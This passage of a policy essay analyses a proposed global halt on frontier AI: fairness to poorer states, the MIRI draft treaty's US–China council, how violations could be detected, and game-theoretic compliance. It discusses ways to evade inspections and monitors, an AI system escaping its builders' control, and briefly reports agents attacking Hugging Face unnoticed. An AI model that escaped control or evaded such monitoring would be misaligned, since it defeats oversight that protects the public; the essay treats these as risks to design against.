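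Häggström's more basic complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand years of life. He also cares about future generations, whom Bostrom openly sets aside in this paper. Bostrom notes that he found in earlier work that even very long delays could be worthwhile for future generations if they made extinction less likely. If those generations counted, a catastrophe would score far below zero. In the example of the sharing regime, a score of −10 instead of 0 would lower the excluded states' break-even point from 17 per cent to about 6 per cent.

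### When a halt is not levelling down

Levelling down means making some people worse off and nobody better off. Giving up a dangerous activity isn't levelling down if the activity was a bad bet. For example, passengers who refuse to board a plane with a failing engine aren't levelling down, even though they all miss their holiday.

Parfit's objection applies only when nobody gains. With scores of 9 and 6, this is the case if the chance of catastrophe is below 17 per cent, because a halt then lowers the expected score of both the builders and the excluded states. Between 17 and 44 per cent, a halt lowers the builders' expected score but raises that of the excluded states, so the builders may dislike it but cannot use Parfit's objection against it. Above 44 per cent, a halt is better for both, and the builders should want it for their own sake.

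Different scores would move the boundaries, but the disagreement would still be about the size of the risk. Two people who agreed on every principle in this debate could still disagree about whether a halt was worth the sacrifice if one put the risk at 5 per cent and the other at 50. Amodei, quoted by Scher and colleagues, puts the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. That range includes the 17 per cent line, so even someone who accepted all the invented scores could not tell from it whether a halt would help or hurt the excluded states.

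## Would the same ban fall equally on every state?

A universal halt would apply one rule to states in very different positions. Capital FM's *Africa is racing to write AI rules, but who are they for?* reports that Africa has about 18 per cent of the world's people and an estimated 0.6 per cent of its data-centre capacity, while the United States has nearly 45 per cent of that capacity. About 4 per cent of the world's people live in the United States, so its capacity per person is roughly 300 times Africa's. If every government stopped frontier development tomorrow, American firms would still have the best models, the chips to run them and the engineers who built them, while Kenyan firms would still be buying access from abroad.

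### The frozen lead

The objection is that a halt prolongs a temporary lead. Followers usually catch up by repeating what the leader did at lower cost. Under the MIRI draft, the largest existing models would stay in use but no one could train a new rival to them, so latecomers could not catch up this way while the halt lasted.

How much a state would lose by being held behind the leaders depends on whether it would otherwise have caught up. China is only months behind and might well have caught up. A middle power that hoped to reach the frontier in ten years would lose that hope. Most poor countries had no prospect of catching up, and their main loss would be the better models they could have bought from others. The states closest to the leaders therefore have the strongest complaint, and they are not the poorest.

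A halt would also give the poorest countries time to build data centres, train engineers and use existing models in clinics and schools while the best systems stopped improving. Many capable models are free to download, which limits what owners can charge for the rest. If only a few states were allowed to build, the poorest countries would face the same ban on frontier development while those states moved further ahead.

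The faults of today's models would persist too. Capital FM cites a 2025 study that found major models supported only 42 of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages, and only four of them consistently. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, Vukosi Marivate, a South African member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, said that models do much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, but that over 1,000 languages have the basis to catch up.

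The limits on training would probably not prevent anyone from adapting a free model to a new language. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per model parameter for each word-piece of text. Adapting a model with 70 billion parameters to ten billion word-pieces of a new language would therefore take about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, less than half of what the MIRI draft lets anyone use without asking. For most African languages, the obstacle is a shortage of written text, not of computing power. But only their owners could improve the best commercial models.

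Existing models would also keep causing harm, and some countries are much less able to cope. High-income countries have 500 incident response teams, while low-income countries have six, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

The leading states would give up the most future advantage, because they would have built and sold the next models and perhaps gained a decisive military edge from them. Trump told the UN that the United States was far ahead of China and everyone else and meant to stay there, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their own proposal, along with costs to industry and financial markets.

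A global halt would deny the leading states the largest future gains, but the states that are behind would stay behind. A company-wide salary freeze works the same way, since executives lose the largest raises and cleaners are still the worst paid. Which effect matters more to a small state depends on what it is worried about. A halt helps a great deal if the state fears domination by whoever builds superintelligence first, because the leaders give up that advantage, but their loss doesn't help a state that wants better hospitals.

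### Who decides under the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft sets the same training limits for every state but gives two of them control of the treaty. The Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints the Director-General, who runs the treaty's technical body. Both members must agree to these decisions, and either can veto what the technical body decides. They could admit other states to the Council or invite some to join a debate.

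Suppose a hospital group in India wanted to train a model on chest scans, and the run was large enough to need approval. Unless officials had exempted medical work, inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to be at the site and consent in writing. Either could refuse or demand changes, and the article does not require them to give a reason. The technical body would also share information about the run with both governments.

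The United States and China would follow the same procedure. An American company would need a Chinese inspector's signature and a Chinese company would need an American inspector's, so each country could block the other. Either could also block India, which would have no veto of its own.

Scher and colleagues write that this arrangement reflects geopolitical realities. No agreement would work without the two countries that do most frontier development, and both will have outsized influence in any case. A small council can also change the rules quickly. Because neither power trusts the other, each needs to check for itself that nobody is breaking the limits. The draft leaves the council's future membership to negotiation, and Scher and colleagues expect it may later include other states with significant power or leverage over AI.

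Mistrust between the two powers justifies some of this. Without inspections, either power could hide a forbidden project in a friendly country's data centre, so each has reason to send inspectors everywhere. Both powers must therefore be able to object, but that is no reason to stop other states from objecting too.

Speed is a weaker reason. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a similar treaty with a much wider council.

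| | MIRI draft | Draft in the book's supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Council | United States and China at first | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members from different regions |
| Making a change to the limits last | Both must agree | Majority of members voting |
| Appointing the Director-General | Both must agree | Two-thirds majority |
| Assembly of all parties | None | One vote each; elects council members and sets overall policy |
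| Who pays | Council members | All parties, on a scale based on the UN's |

In the wider draft, the council votes if it can't reach consensus on a change within 24 hours. Both drafts let the Director-General change a limit at once when waiting would be dangerous, and the change stands for thirty days without the council's approval. A bigger council would therefore cause little delay in an emergency. It matters more that the United States and China would have no veto, and that the ten elected members could outvote all five permanent ones.

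The two-member council could also undo the halt. The Director-General decides which work is safe enough to exempt from the training limits, but the United States and China can dismiss him or her, and no other state can veto an exemption. The treaty would still forbid superintelligence, but these two would have the final say on whether a project came too close to it. If they agreed to treat each other's projects as safe, they could resume frontier development while every other state remained bound, which would turn the halt into an exclusive regime without any amendment to the treaty.

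The two powers are unlikely to agree at first to let themselves build, because they are rivals and each would be allowing the other's programme. Agreement becomes more likely if they come to trust each other, or to fear a third country more than each other. The MIRI draft puts the same limits on what every state may build but gives some states more say in decisions, and the limits stay equal only as long as the two powers keep each other in check.

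### Scientific preserves

The hardwired pause would keep some training-capable chips in internationally governed preserves for open research. Scientists everywhere could read the results, but the people running the experiments would also learn things that rarely get published, such as which methods failed. Only those researchers would have recent practice when the pause ended. Many of them would probably live in the host country, which could also seize the chips if it broke the agreement. Since the leading powers already have most of the chips, the cheapest plan would be to turn some of their data centres into preserves, which would make those powers the hosts.

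Richer countries built many of the world's largest telescopes in Chile, and Chilean astronomers get about a tenth of the observing time in return. Preserves could likewise reserve time for scientists from countries with no training chips of their own.

States could also put the preserves in countries without a frontier programme, which would be less able to exploit the chips if they seized them. But a small host could not keep out a great power determined to take the chips, and every extra site would need its own guards and inspectors. One or two sites with time reserved for outsiders might be a fair balance, but the leading states would have to send their chips somewhere they did not control.

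### What poorer and middle-income states have said

UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill told Goldberg that 135 countries mentioned AI in their UN General Assembly speeches in September 2026, up from about 50 the year before (*A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*).

Some of these states want limits. South Africa, Kenya, Kazakhstan and Türkiye were among the 22 signatories of "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which Finland and Norway launched that month. The signatories ask companies to test models before release, and ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, help verify them and convene governments when AI crosses agreed thresholds. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), they also want countries in every region to have the expertise to evaluate models, so that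 the gap in who benefits does not widen. By November, 32 states had signed. But enikos.gr's *AI* noted that the call does not ask anyone to slow or pause development.

Other statements put access to AI first. In November a UN committee approved a Russian draft resolution by 79 votes to 57. According to Russia, as reported by CNews, the resolution calls for wider access to AI for developing countries and warns against a monopoly by a few companies and states. Brazil, China, Egypt, India and Iran voted for it, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026). China had already accused some major powers of trying to keep their technological superiority through monopoly, though the MIRI draft would give China one of only two vetoes.

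In the same debate, Cuba said that developing countries need a meaningful role in creating AI, as well as in using and governing it, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). This could be an argument against a halt, which would stop every country, including developing ones, from creating frontier AI. But the vote is weak evidence about support for a halt. The resolution covers only non-military AI. Canada, Australia and New Zealand opposed it mainly on procedural grounds, and Paraguay also voted against it. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part properly in the next round of UN talks.

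Several governments seem to want some control over the models they use more than they want to build a frontier model. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said that not every country needs its own frontier model, but that African countries need enough expertise to make meaningful choices, according to KT Press' *AI Governance Cannot Be Inclusive Without Countries That Do Not Build AI* (2026). Rwanda's prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, said at the same event that "inclusion without capacity is ceremonial", because most states will be unable to assess a frontier model for years.

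Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants buyers of AI to be able to cut off a foreign model in an emergency, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks* reported that she also wants countries to develop AI locally, and that she warned inequality will grow if the capacity to develop and govern AI stays in a few wealthy regions.

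A government can want both restraint on AI and access to it. Kenya's president, William Ruto, signed the September call (Radio Generation, *Kenya joins 20 nations in demanding stronger AI safeguards*, 2026). Within days, his country had also signed a declaration with Anthropic on cooperation in responsible AI and research (Whitehead, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*, 2026).

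Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, goes further than any of these governments. He wants every country to halt work on the most dangerous abilities and shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements (Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Brazil's market might be large enough to influence a company by shutting it out, but Barbados's would not be.

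None of the government statements endorses or rejects a universal halt. They would be most compatible with a halt that kept existing models available and gave smaller states a say, and less compatible with a halt run by two powers. They would be least compatible with an exclusive regime run by two or three governments, because it would create the monopoly that many of these states oppose.

### Repairs and their costs

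The simplest fix is to guarantee every party access to existing models. Scher and colleagues suggest access to AI infrastructure as a reward for joining. But the governments that grant this access could also withdraw it, and a country whose hospitals relied on an American model would hesitate to oppose the United States on other issues. A firmer guarantee would let suppliers cut off a member state only after the treaty body had found a violation. This would slow the response to real violations, and suppliers would still need to block individuals who tried to make weapons. Keeping a copy of each model in every region would protect buyers better, but it would also create more places from which a model could be stolen.

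Access to a model is of little use without the computing power to run it. Participants at UN talks in July discussed sharing AI chips among the countries of a region, Berliner Zeitung reported, but this is still only a proposal. UN Secretary-General Guterres has proposed a fund for AI capacity with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the declaration from the Barbados summit names no donors.

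If the fund spent all $3 billion on H100 chips, it could buy about 96,000 at 2025 prices. A single centre with that many chips could exceed the training limit within hours, because chips that run large models can also train them. If the chips were split equally among ten centres, each centre would need ten times as long, but inspectors would have ten sites to watch. The chips used in the hardwired pause would avoid this problem, but countries using them would depend on the companies whose models the chips could run.

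Shared centres could also take a long time to build. Under the MIRI draft, states must announce each transfer of AI chips at least 14 days ahead and wait for the technical body to approve it. Each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, so either one could hold up a new data centre in Africa indefinitely. A right to chips for approved uses would prevent this but give inspectors less time to investigate a suspicious buyer.

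Adding members to the council would address the question of who decides, but giving every member a veto would be dangerous. Officials have to keep lowering the limits as training methods improve, and with a veto, any one member could let an emergency reduction lapse after thirty days. Majority voting avoids this, but in a council of fifteen, eight states could raise the limits over American and Chinese objections, so the two powers would probably refuse to sign such a treaty.

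A compromise would keep both vetoes but also require a majority of elected members to approve any exemption or increase in the limits. The elected members could not block a reduction. Some useful projects would wait longer or fail to get approval, but the United States and China could no longer exempt each other on their own. The elected members would need experts who could judge a training run for themselves. Rwanda has offered to host a regional centre for testing AI, which could train some of these experts, though every additional person who sees a company's code could leak it.

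An end date would prevent the ban from becoming permanent, but when it expired, the leading states would still have the most chips and engineers. Poor countries would again be allowed to build frontier AI but could hardly do so, and AI might be no safer.

States could instead apply the end date to the two-power council and keep the training limits in force. After five years, for example, the council would have to admit elected members. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how a deadline can help the weaker parties. It originally ran for 25 years, so in 1995 the states without nuclear weapons could bargain over its renewal. They gave up that leverage when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely. A deadline for widening the AI council would preserve some leverage for smaller states, but the United States or China might leave the treaty to avoid sharing power.

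## Could violations of a global halt be detected?

Neither the United States nor China is likely to agree to a halt unless it can tell whether the other is cheating. Inspectors would have to find existing AI chips, track new ones, check that nobody is using them to train forbidden models, and detect forbidden research. They could do the first two largely with sales records, site visits and spies. Checking how chips are used would require either equipment that is still unfinished or far more access than AI companies now give outsiders. Forbidden research is the hardest to detect because much of it needs only a handful of chips.

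### Finding the chips that exist

The MIRI draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s without registering them. An H100 can do 990 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and a well-run training job uses about half of that speed. Sixteen chips therefore manage

16 × 990 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second

At that speed they need about 15 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations, where the draft starts to require approval, and about four years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, where it prohibits the run. Scher and colleagues give half these times because they assume less precise 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast. The times below use the 16-bit speed. At either speed, a permitted cluster is too slow to be much of a threat when the treaty begins. A larger, hidden cluster is the greater danger.

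| Hidden cluster | How hard it is to find, according to Scher and colleagues | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | Easy | 6 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 2 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 3 weeks |
| 100 | Starting to become difficult | 8 months |
| 16 | Difficult | 4 years |

Large clusters are easy to find because of the electricity they use. One H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the power lines, substations and waste heat. Sixteen H100s need about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as five electric ovens. For smaller clusters, the authorities would rely on a legal duty to report them, manufacturers' sales records, interviews with technicians, and informants.

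Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Small clusters would take longer. The draft treaty sets a 120-day deadline for registering clusters, but according to its appendix, the smallest ones are expected to take until the second year.

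Sales records also don't show where smuggled chips ended up. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for a hundred hidden sites with 1,000 chips each, each of which could complete a prohibited training run in three weeks.

Domestic police can search for chips hidden by a private owner, but a government that hides chips controls the police, so foreign inspectors need a right to enter suspicious sites. The draft gives them access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country, but only if the United States and China both agree, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but inspectors still wouldn't know what was in the building. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter because it lets members demand a short-notice inspection that the host has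 no right to refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that no member has ever demanded one.

### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at these factories could count the chips and follow each one to a registered data centre. They could tell AI chips from phone chips by the large amount of fast memory attached.

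Nobody runs such a system today, but inspectors have done similar work. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of each other's former missile factories, weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile, and X-ray some of them. Taiwan's position is awkward because most states don't recognise it, but it already admits international nuclear inspectors under a special arrangement, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar one for chips.

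The largest gap is China's own chip industry. Its output is small next to Nvidia's but can still amount to many chips, and what unrecorded chips can train depends on how many there are, not on their share of the world's supply. Inspectors would therefore need the same access to Chinese factories as to TSMC's, and the draft would stop AI chip production at any factory they could not monitor.

If tracking works, the passage of time partly helps inspectors. AI chips usually last only a few years, so a hidden stock would shrink unless its owner found a new supply.

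Chips might eventually report their own location. Scher and Thiergart describe a design in which a chip answers signals from servers around the world, and the delay in each answer shows the farthest it could be from that server. This would reduce the need for visits. But the chip would prove its identity with a secret key, and anyone who obtained the key could make the chip seem to be somewhere else. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips secure enough to resist a competent state would take two to five years to develop. In the year after that estimate appeared, Scher and colleagues saw little progress.

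### Telling training from inference

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check what the chips are being used for. One method is to account for the chips' computing time. The owner declares every job, and inspectors verify as many as they can, then calculate whether the unverified time would be enough for a forbidden training run.

The draft's limit makes violations very hard to detect. A forbidden run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations takes about 560,000 chip-hours, less than 1 per cent of the roughly 72 million that a data centre with 100,000 H100s has each month. Inspectors who accounted for 99 per cent of the centre's work could still miss one such run every month.

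*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mostly at the American research organisation RAND, doesn't claim that kind of accuracy. It is about detecting the use of thousands of chips over several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would do about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, five times the MIRI limit. Baker and colleagues warn that methods based on samples and estimates may not be able to tell smaller violations from statistical noise.

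Inspectors would need to check that declared work is genuine and follows the rules, that registered data centres do no undeclared work, and that no large data centre is hidden. A cheater will try to evade whichever check is weakest. Suppose three independent methods each have a 50 per cent chance of catching forbidden training in a registered data centre. Together they would catch it about 88 per cent of the time. But if inspectors have only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, a careful cheater will build one to avoid the stronger check.

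To make each check harder to defeat, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification.

| Layer | How it would work | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips keep a trustworthy record of what they run | Some chips have such features, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Design |
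| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate how much work the chips did | Design |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations and receive protection | Ready, and in use in other fields |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Ready, and in use under other treaties |
| National intelligence | States spy on each other's projects | Already in use |

Each layer is meant to verify compliance by itself once fully built, so a cheater would have to defeat several. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every practical problem they identified, and interviewed 18 experts to look for errors and omissions. But the solutions are still theoretical, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the layers that rely on chips and devices until there is much more research and testing. The layers that rely on people are ready, but nobody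 knows how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

Confidential Computing, a feature of some chips, is the closest thing to a working technical tool. It lets one party test another's secret model without either seeing the other's data. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic to evaluate a model's safety. Both parties wanted the pilot to succeed, however, and Baker and colleagues expect that determined attackers could break the current versions.

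A simpler idea is to slow the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, whereas chips that run a finished model mostly pass text in and out. Scher and Thiergart describe, as an example, groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

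The limit would stop a large data centre from training one very large model. By the arithmetic above, however, a single group of 128 H100s could reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about six months. To prevent that, the groups would have to be smaller, or inspectors would have to check that no group spent months on one job. New methods of training over slow connections would weaken the limit further.

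Most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart survey need years of development. They remain hopeful because physical access can often replace missing technology. The draft treaty's last resort, switching off chips that inspectors can't check, also needs no new technology.

Inspectors would have to look for hidden chips under both a halt and an exclusive regime. Under a halt, they would also have to check that the world's largest data centres were not training frontier models, which an exclusive regime would allow in the licensed states. Although these data centres are the easiest to find, it is hardest to verify what they are being used for.

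### Inspectors inside the laboratories

Choussat and Khoja (2026) of the Center for AI Safety, in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, think governments can detect violations with existing technology. They propose that American and Chinese inspectors work inside the other country's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around laboratories and data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything. They could also direct AI agents to search the records for signs of a violation.

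Choussat and Khoja compare hiding a large training run from such inspectors to taking off in a plane without air traffic control noticing. They also expect that inspectors could enforce more specific rules, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves or limits on improving existing models. Companies already keep most of the necessary records, so inspectors would mainly need permission to read them.

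Proponents of placing inspectors in AI laboratories report no trial of the idea, and their evidence comes from other fields. American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades, and US regulators have kept inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. These cases show that rivals and companies will accept inspectors if they see enough reason to. But inspecting an AI laboratory would be harder than counting warheads, which don't change. An inspector would have to understand thousands of changing pieces of code and decide which of them broke the rules.

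The inspectors would also depend on the company's own records. OpenAI had full access to its own systems and still missed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. A months-long training run on thousands of chips should be easier to spot than misbehaving agents, but a foreign inspector is still unlikely to see everything, especially if the company or its government wants to hide something.

Companies will object that inspections would reveal their secrets to rivals. Choussat and Khoja reply that states can already steal most of them through hackers, bribed employees or staff who change jobs. That may be true, but inspection would spread the secrets more quickly and reliably than theft does. If the halt later broke down, each country would know the other's best methods, and the race could resume faster than before. The confidential tools that Baker and colleagues want to build would reduce this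 problem by letting inspectors check whether a company had broken a rule without seeing its code.

Inspecting known laboratories does not reveal unknown ones, so Choussat and Khoja would also use chip records, satellite images and electricity data. They think this could allow many years of delay while engineers developed better equipment. That seems plausible for large projects at known companies. The proposal needs a great deal of political will, but otherwise relies on what inspectors already know how to do.

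### Noticing forbidden research

Research leaves much less evidence than training does. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett of the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of these methods took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s is half of what the MIRI draft lets people keep without registering, so a researcher could do this work on legal equipment. Scher knows of no way to reliably find every cluster of that size.

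Researchers would still have to test their ideas on more chips, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models. The final model would also need a large training run. If that run took place in a registered data centre, inspectors who reviewed the code might notice a method that was not on the approved list. A secret group would therefore need hidden chips to make full use of its discoveries.

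Few people have the skills to develop frontier AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies and that only hundreds of them are critical to progress. States could keep track of many of these people, interview them, and pay them to do something else, as the United States and its partners did with Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. Most researchers would probably stop once the work became a crime. Scher guesses informally that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

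He lists 28 ways to verify or support a ban on research. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work would be straightforward to introduce. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers one model for paying informants. It gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the fines it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Automatic review of a company's code is promising but less ready, because the company might trick the AI reviewing it.

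Whistleblowers are much better at exposing large projects than small ones. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it each year, independently of the others. The chance of exposure within a year would be 99 per cent with 100 insiders, 40 per cent with ten and 14 per cent with three. Governments can also choose people who are less likely than average to talk.

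AI that can do research would make violations harder to detect. A secret project might then need chips but hardly any people, so there would be fewer people to interview or report it. Companies could watch for forbidden research by AI in registered data centres, as they already watch for attempts to make biological weapons, but they could not watch copies running on hidden chips. For this reason, Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Inspectors would have a much easier job if a halt began before AI could replace most researchers.

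### How better algorithms erode a fixed limit

Forbidden research matters because it reduces the number of chips a violator needs. The MIRI draft takes its figure of a threefold fall each year from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r every year, the time until it has fallen a hundredfold is

ln 100 / ln r

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, the requirement falls 100-fold in 4.2 years. By then, the 16 H100s that anyone may keep could do in 15 days what used to take them four years. A secret project that once needed 10,000 H100s, which inspectors could probably find, would need only 100.

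The first row of the table uses the estimate from the MIRI draft. The next two are assumptions that show the effect of faster progress. In the last row, restrictions on research cut the threefold pace by two-thirds.

| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Time until 1,000 H100s can do the work of 10,000 | Time until 100 can |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
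| Sixtyfold | 7 months | 1.1 years |
| About 1.4-fold | 6.3 years | 12.6 years |

Nobody knows which row would apply under a halt. The threefold rate is an average from years in which anyone could work on the problem. A single discovery as important as the transformer could produce about two years of such progress at once, and AI that did research by itself could speed up everything. But Scher cites work by Gundlach and colleagues which found that several of the most important improvements have different effects in small and large training runs. Savings measured in very large runs might therefore not carry over fully to a small hidden cluster.

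The effect of restricting research is also uncertain. If research effort fell to 10 per cent of its old level and progress slowed in proportion, a hundredfold reduction would take about 42 years. Progress would probably slow by less than that, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas. But even in the last row of the table, inspectors have three times as long as they would with no restrictions, and the MIRI draft restricts research to gain this extra time.

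Officials could also keep lowering the limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a panel of experts test new models and lower the threshold whenever one reaches a given score with less computing than before. But the panel could respond only to progress it saw, and a secret group would not submit its models. The limit would also soon become impractically low. At the threefold rate, officials would have to cut the 16-chip limit to five chips after one year, and to less than one after three, to keep it equally strict.

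### For how long, and for what size of project?

If inspectors have the access Choussat and Khoja describe, two kinds of violation could probably be detected at the start of a halt. One is a secret project with 10,000 or more H100s in one place, and the other is a training run of several months on thousands of chips in a registered data centre. Whether a project with 1,000 hidden chips escaped notice would depend mainly on informants and spies. To find a project with fewer than 100 chips, inspectors would mostly have to rely on luck.

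How much protection this gives depends on how many chips a dangerous project would need, which nobody knows. If it would need 10,000 when the halt begins, and that number falls to a third each year, the project could stop being easy to detect within about two years and become very hard to find after four. If it would need 100,000, those times are about four and six years. Effective restrictions on research could triple these times.

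Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can hold a fixed limit indefinitely. They would use the time it provides to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. For a halt of about five years, like the one Finke recommends, detection could probably be good enough if governments opened their laboratories and restricted research from the start. No existing method could be relied on for the decades that Scher and colleagues think a halt might need.

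## Would the leading powers comply, and who would stop a state that refused?

Catching a violation achieves little unless the violator minds being caught or somebody will act on the evidence. Critics of a halt often doubt both, arguing that each great power would gain by cheating and that nobody could safely punish it.

### When would a government rather stop?

Suppose the United States and China must each choose whether to stop or build. Using invented numbers, say each values sole control of superintelligence at 10, its rival's sole control at 0, and today's balance of power at 5. A state that builds alone gains sole control, and if both build, each has an even chance of gaining it. If either or both build, there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that strikes both countries.

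Some officials might think a catastrophe is no worse than defeat and also score it 0. A lone builder would then expect 0.9 × 10 = 9, and two builders would expect 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 each. The American score comes first in each cell.

| | China stops | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **United States stops** | 5, 5 | 0, 9 |
| **United States builds** | 9, 0 | 4.5, 4.5 |

The United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma. Each scores more by building, whatever the other does, so both build and get 4.5, although they would each get 5 if neither built.

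If both governments think a catastrophe would be far worse than defeat and score it −50, a government that builds alone has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

| | China stops | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **United States stops** | 5, 5 | −5, 4 |
| **United States builds** | 4, −5 | −0.5, −0.5 |

Each state would now prefer to stop if the other stops, but would still prefer to build if the other builds. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. A halt can last because neither side gains by breaking it, but a race can also last because neither side dares to stop first.

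The chance of catastrophe has not changed between the two tables, only how bad the governments think it would be. If c is the chance of catastrophe and −K is its score, a state prefers to stop alongside its rival when

(1 − c) × 10 − c × K < 5, so c > 5/(10 + K)

| Score for a catastrophe | A state stops if its rival stops and the chance of catastrophe exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0, the same as defeat | 50% |
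| −10 | 25% |
| −50 | 8% |
| −90 | 5% |

Whether a state complies also depends on how likely it thinks it is to win a race. If American officials in the first table expected to win four times out of five, racing would be worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 to them, and they would refuse a halt worth 5 even if China were certain to comply. But if each side would discover the other's project at once and start its own, a state that cheated would get an even race, worth 4.5, instead of an easy victory. That is less than the 5 from a halt, so good inspections could make a halt worth keeping even for governments that think defeat is as bad as extinction.

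### *The Manhattan Trap*

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the leading powers face a trust dilemma. They start by assuming, as advocates of an American race do, that superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive.

If an AI system could defeat any army, a rival would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. Such a system would also be disastrous if it escaped control, and its abilities would have to grow so fast that its builders would have little time to learn to control it. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a rational state would build such a system only if it expected its rival to build one.

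In their illustrative scores, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it builds alone, 1 if both build, and 0 if it alone holds back. They infer that "verification could be far from perfect and still enable cooperation". With these scores, that is right. A state that thinks its rival will stop with probability p should stop too when

10 × p > 2 × p + 1 × (1 − p), so p > 1/9

It needs only 11 per cent confidence in its rival. But the second table is also a trust dilemma, and there the same calculation gives 82 per cent, because a state loses much more if its rival cheats and gains less if both hold back. *The Manhattan Trap* establishes the order of the scores but not how far apart they are, so it can't show how good the inspections must be.

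In one less encouraging example, American officials see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their own system, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they do not. If they think Chinese domination would be as bad as extinction, they will build. To change their minds, a treaty would have to reduce the chance of China building to below 10 per cent.

The assumption that states act as single rational agents is also doubtful. A superintelligence that let a handful of people rule without opposition would endanger the country but might tempt its leader. Many leaders may not believe in the danger. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. That would make them less eager to race for it, but also less willing to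 give anything up to prevent it.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic only about a treaty on superintelligence projects, which they think would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. They expect arms control for AI in general to fail, because armies and businesses use the same systems and inspectors would learn too many secrets. A halt on frontier AI falls between the two. It would cover the models that companies sell and armies adopt, so inspections would probably reveal more of each side's secrets than Katzke and Futerman suppose.

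### *The Selfish Moratorium*

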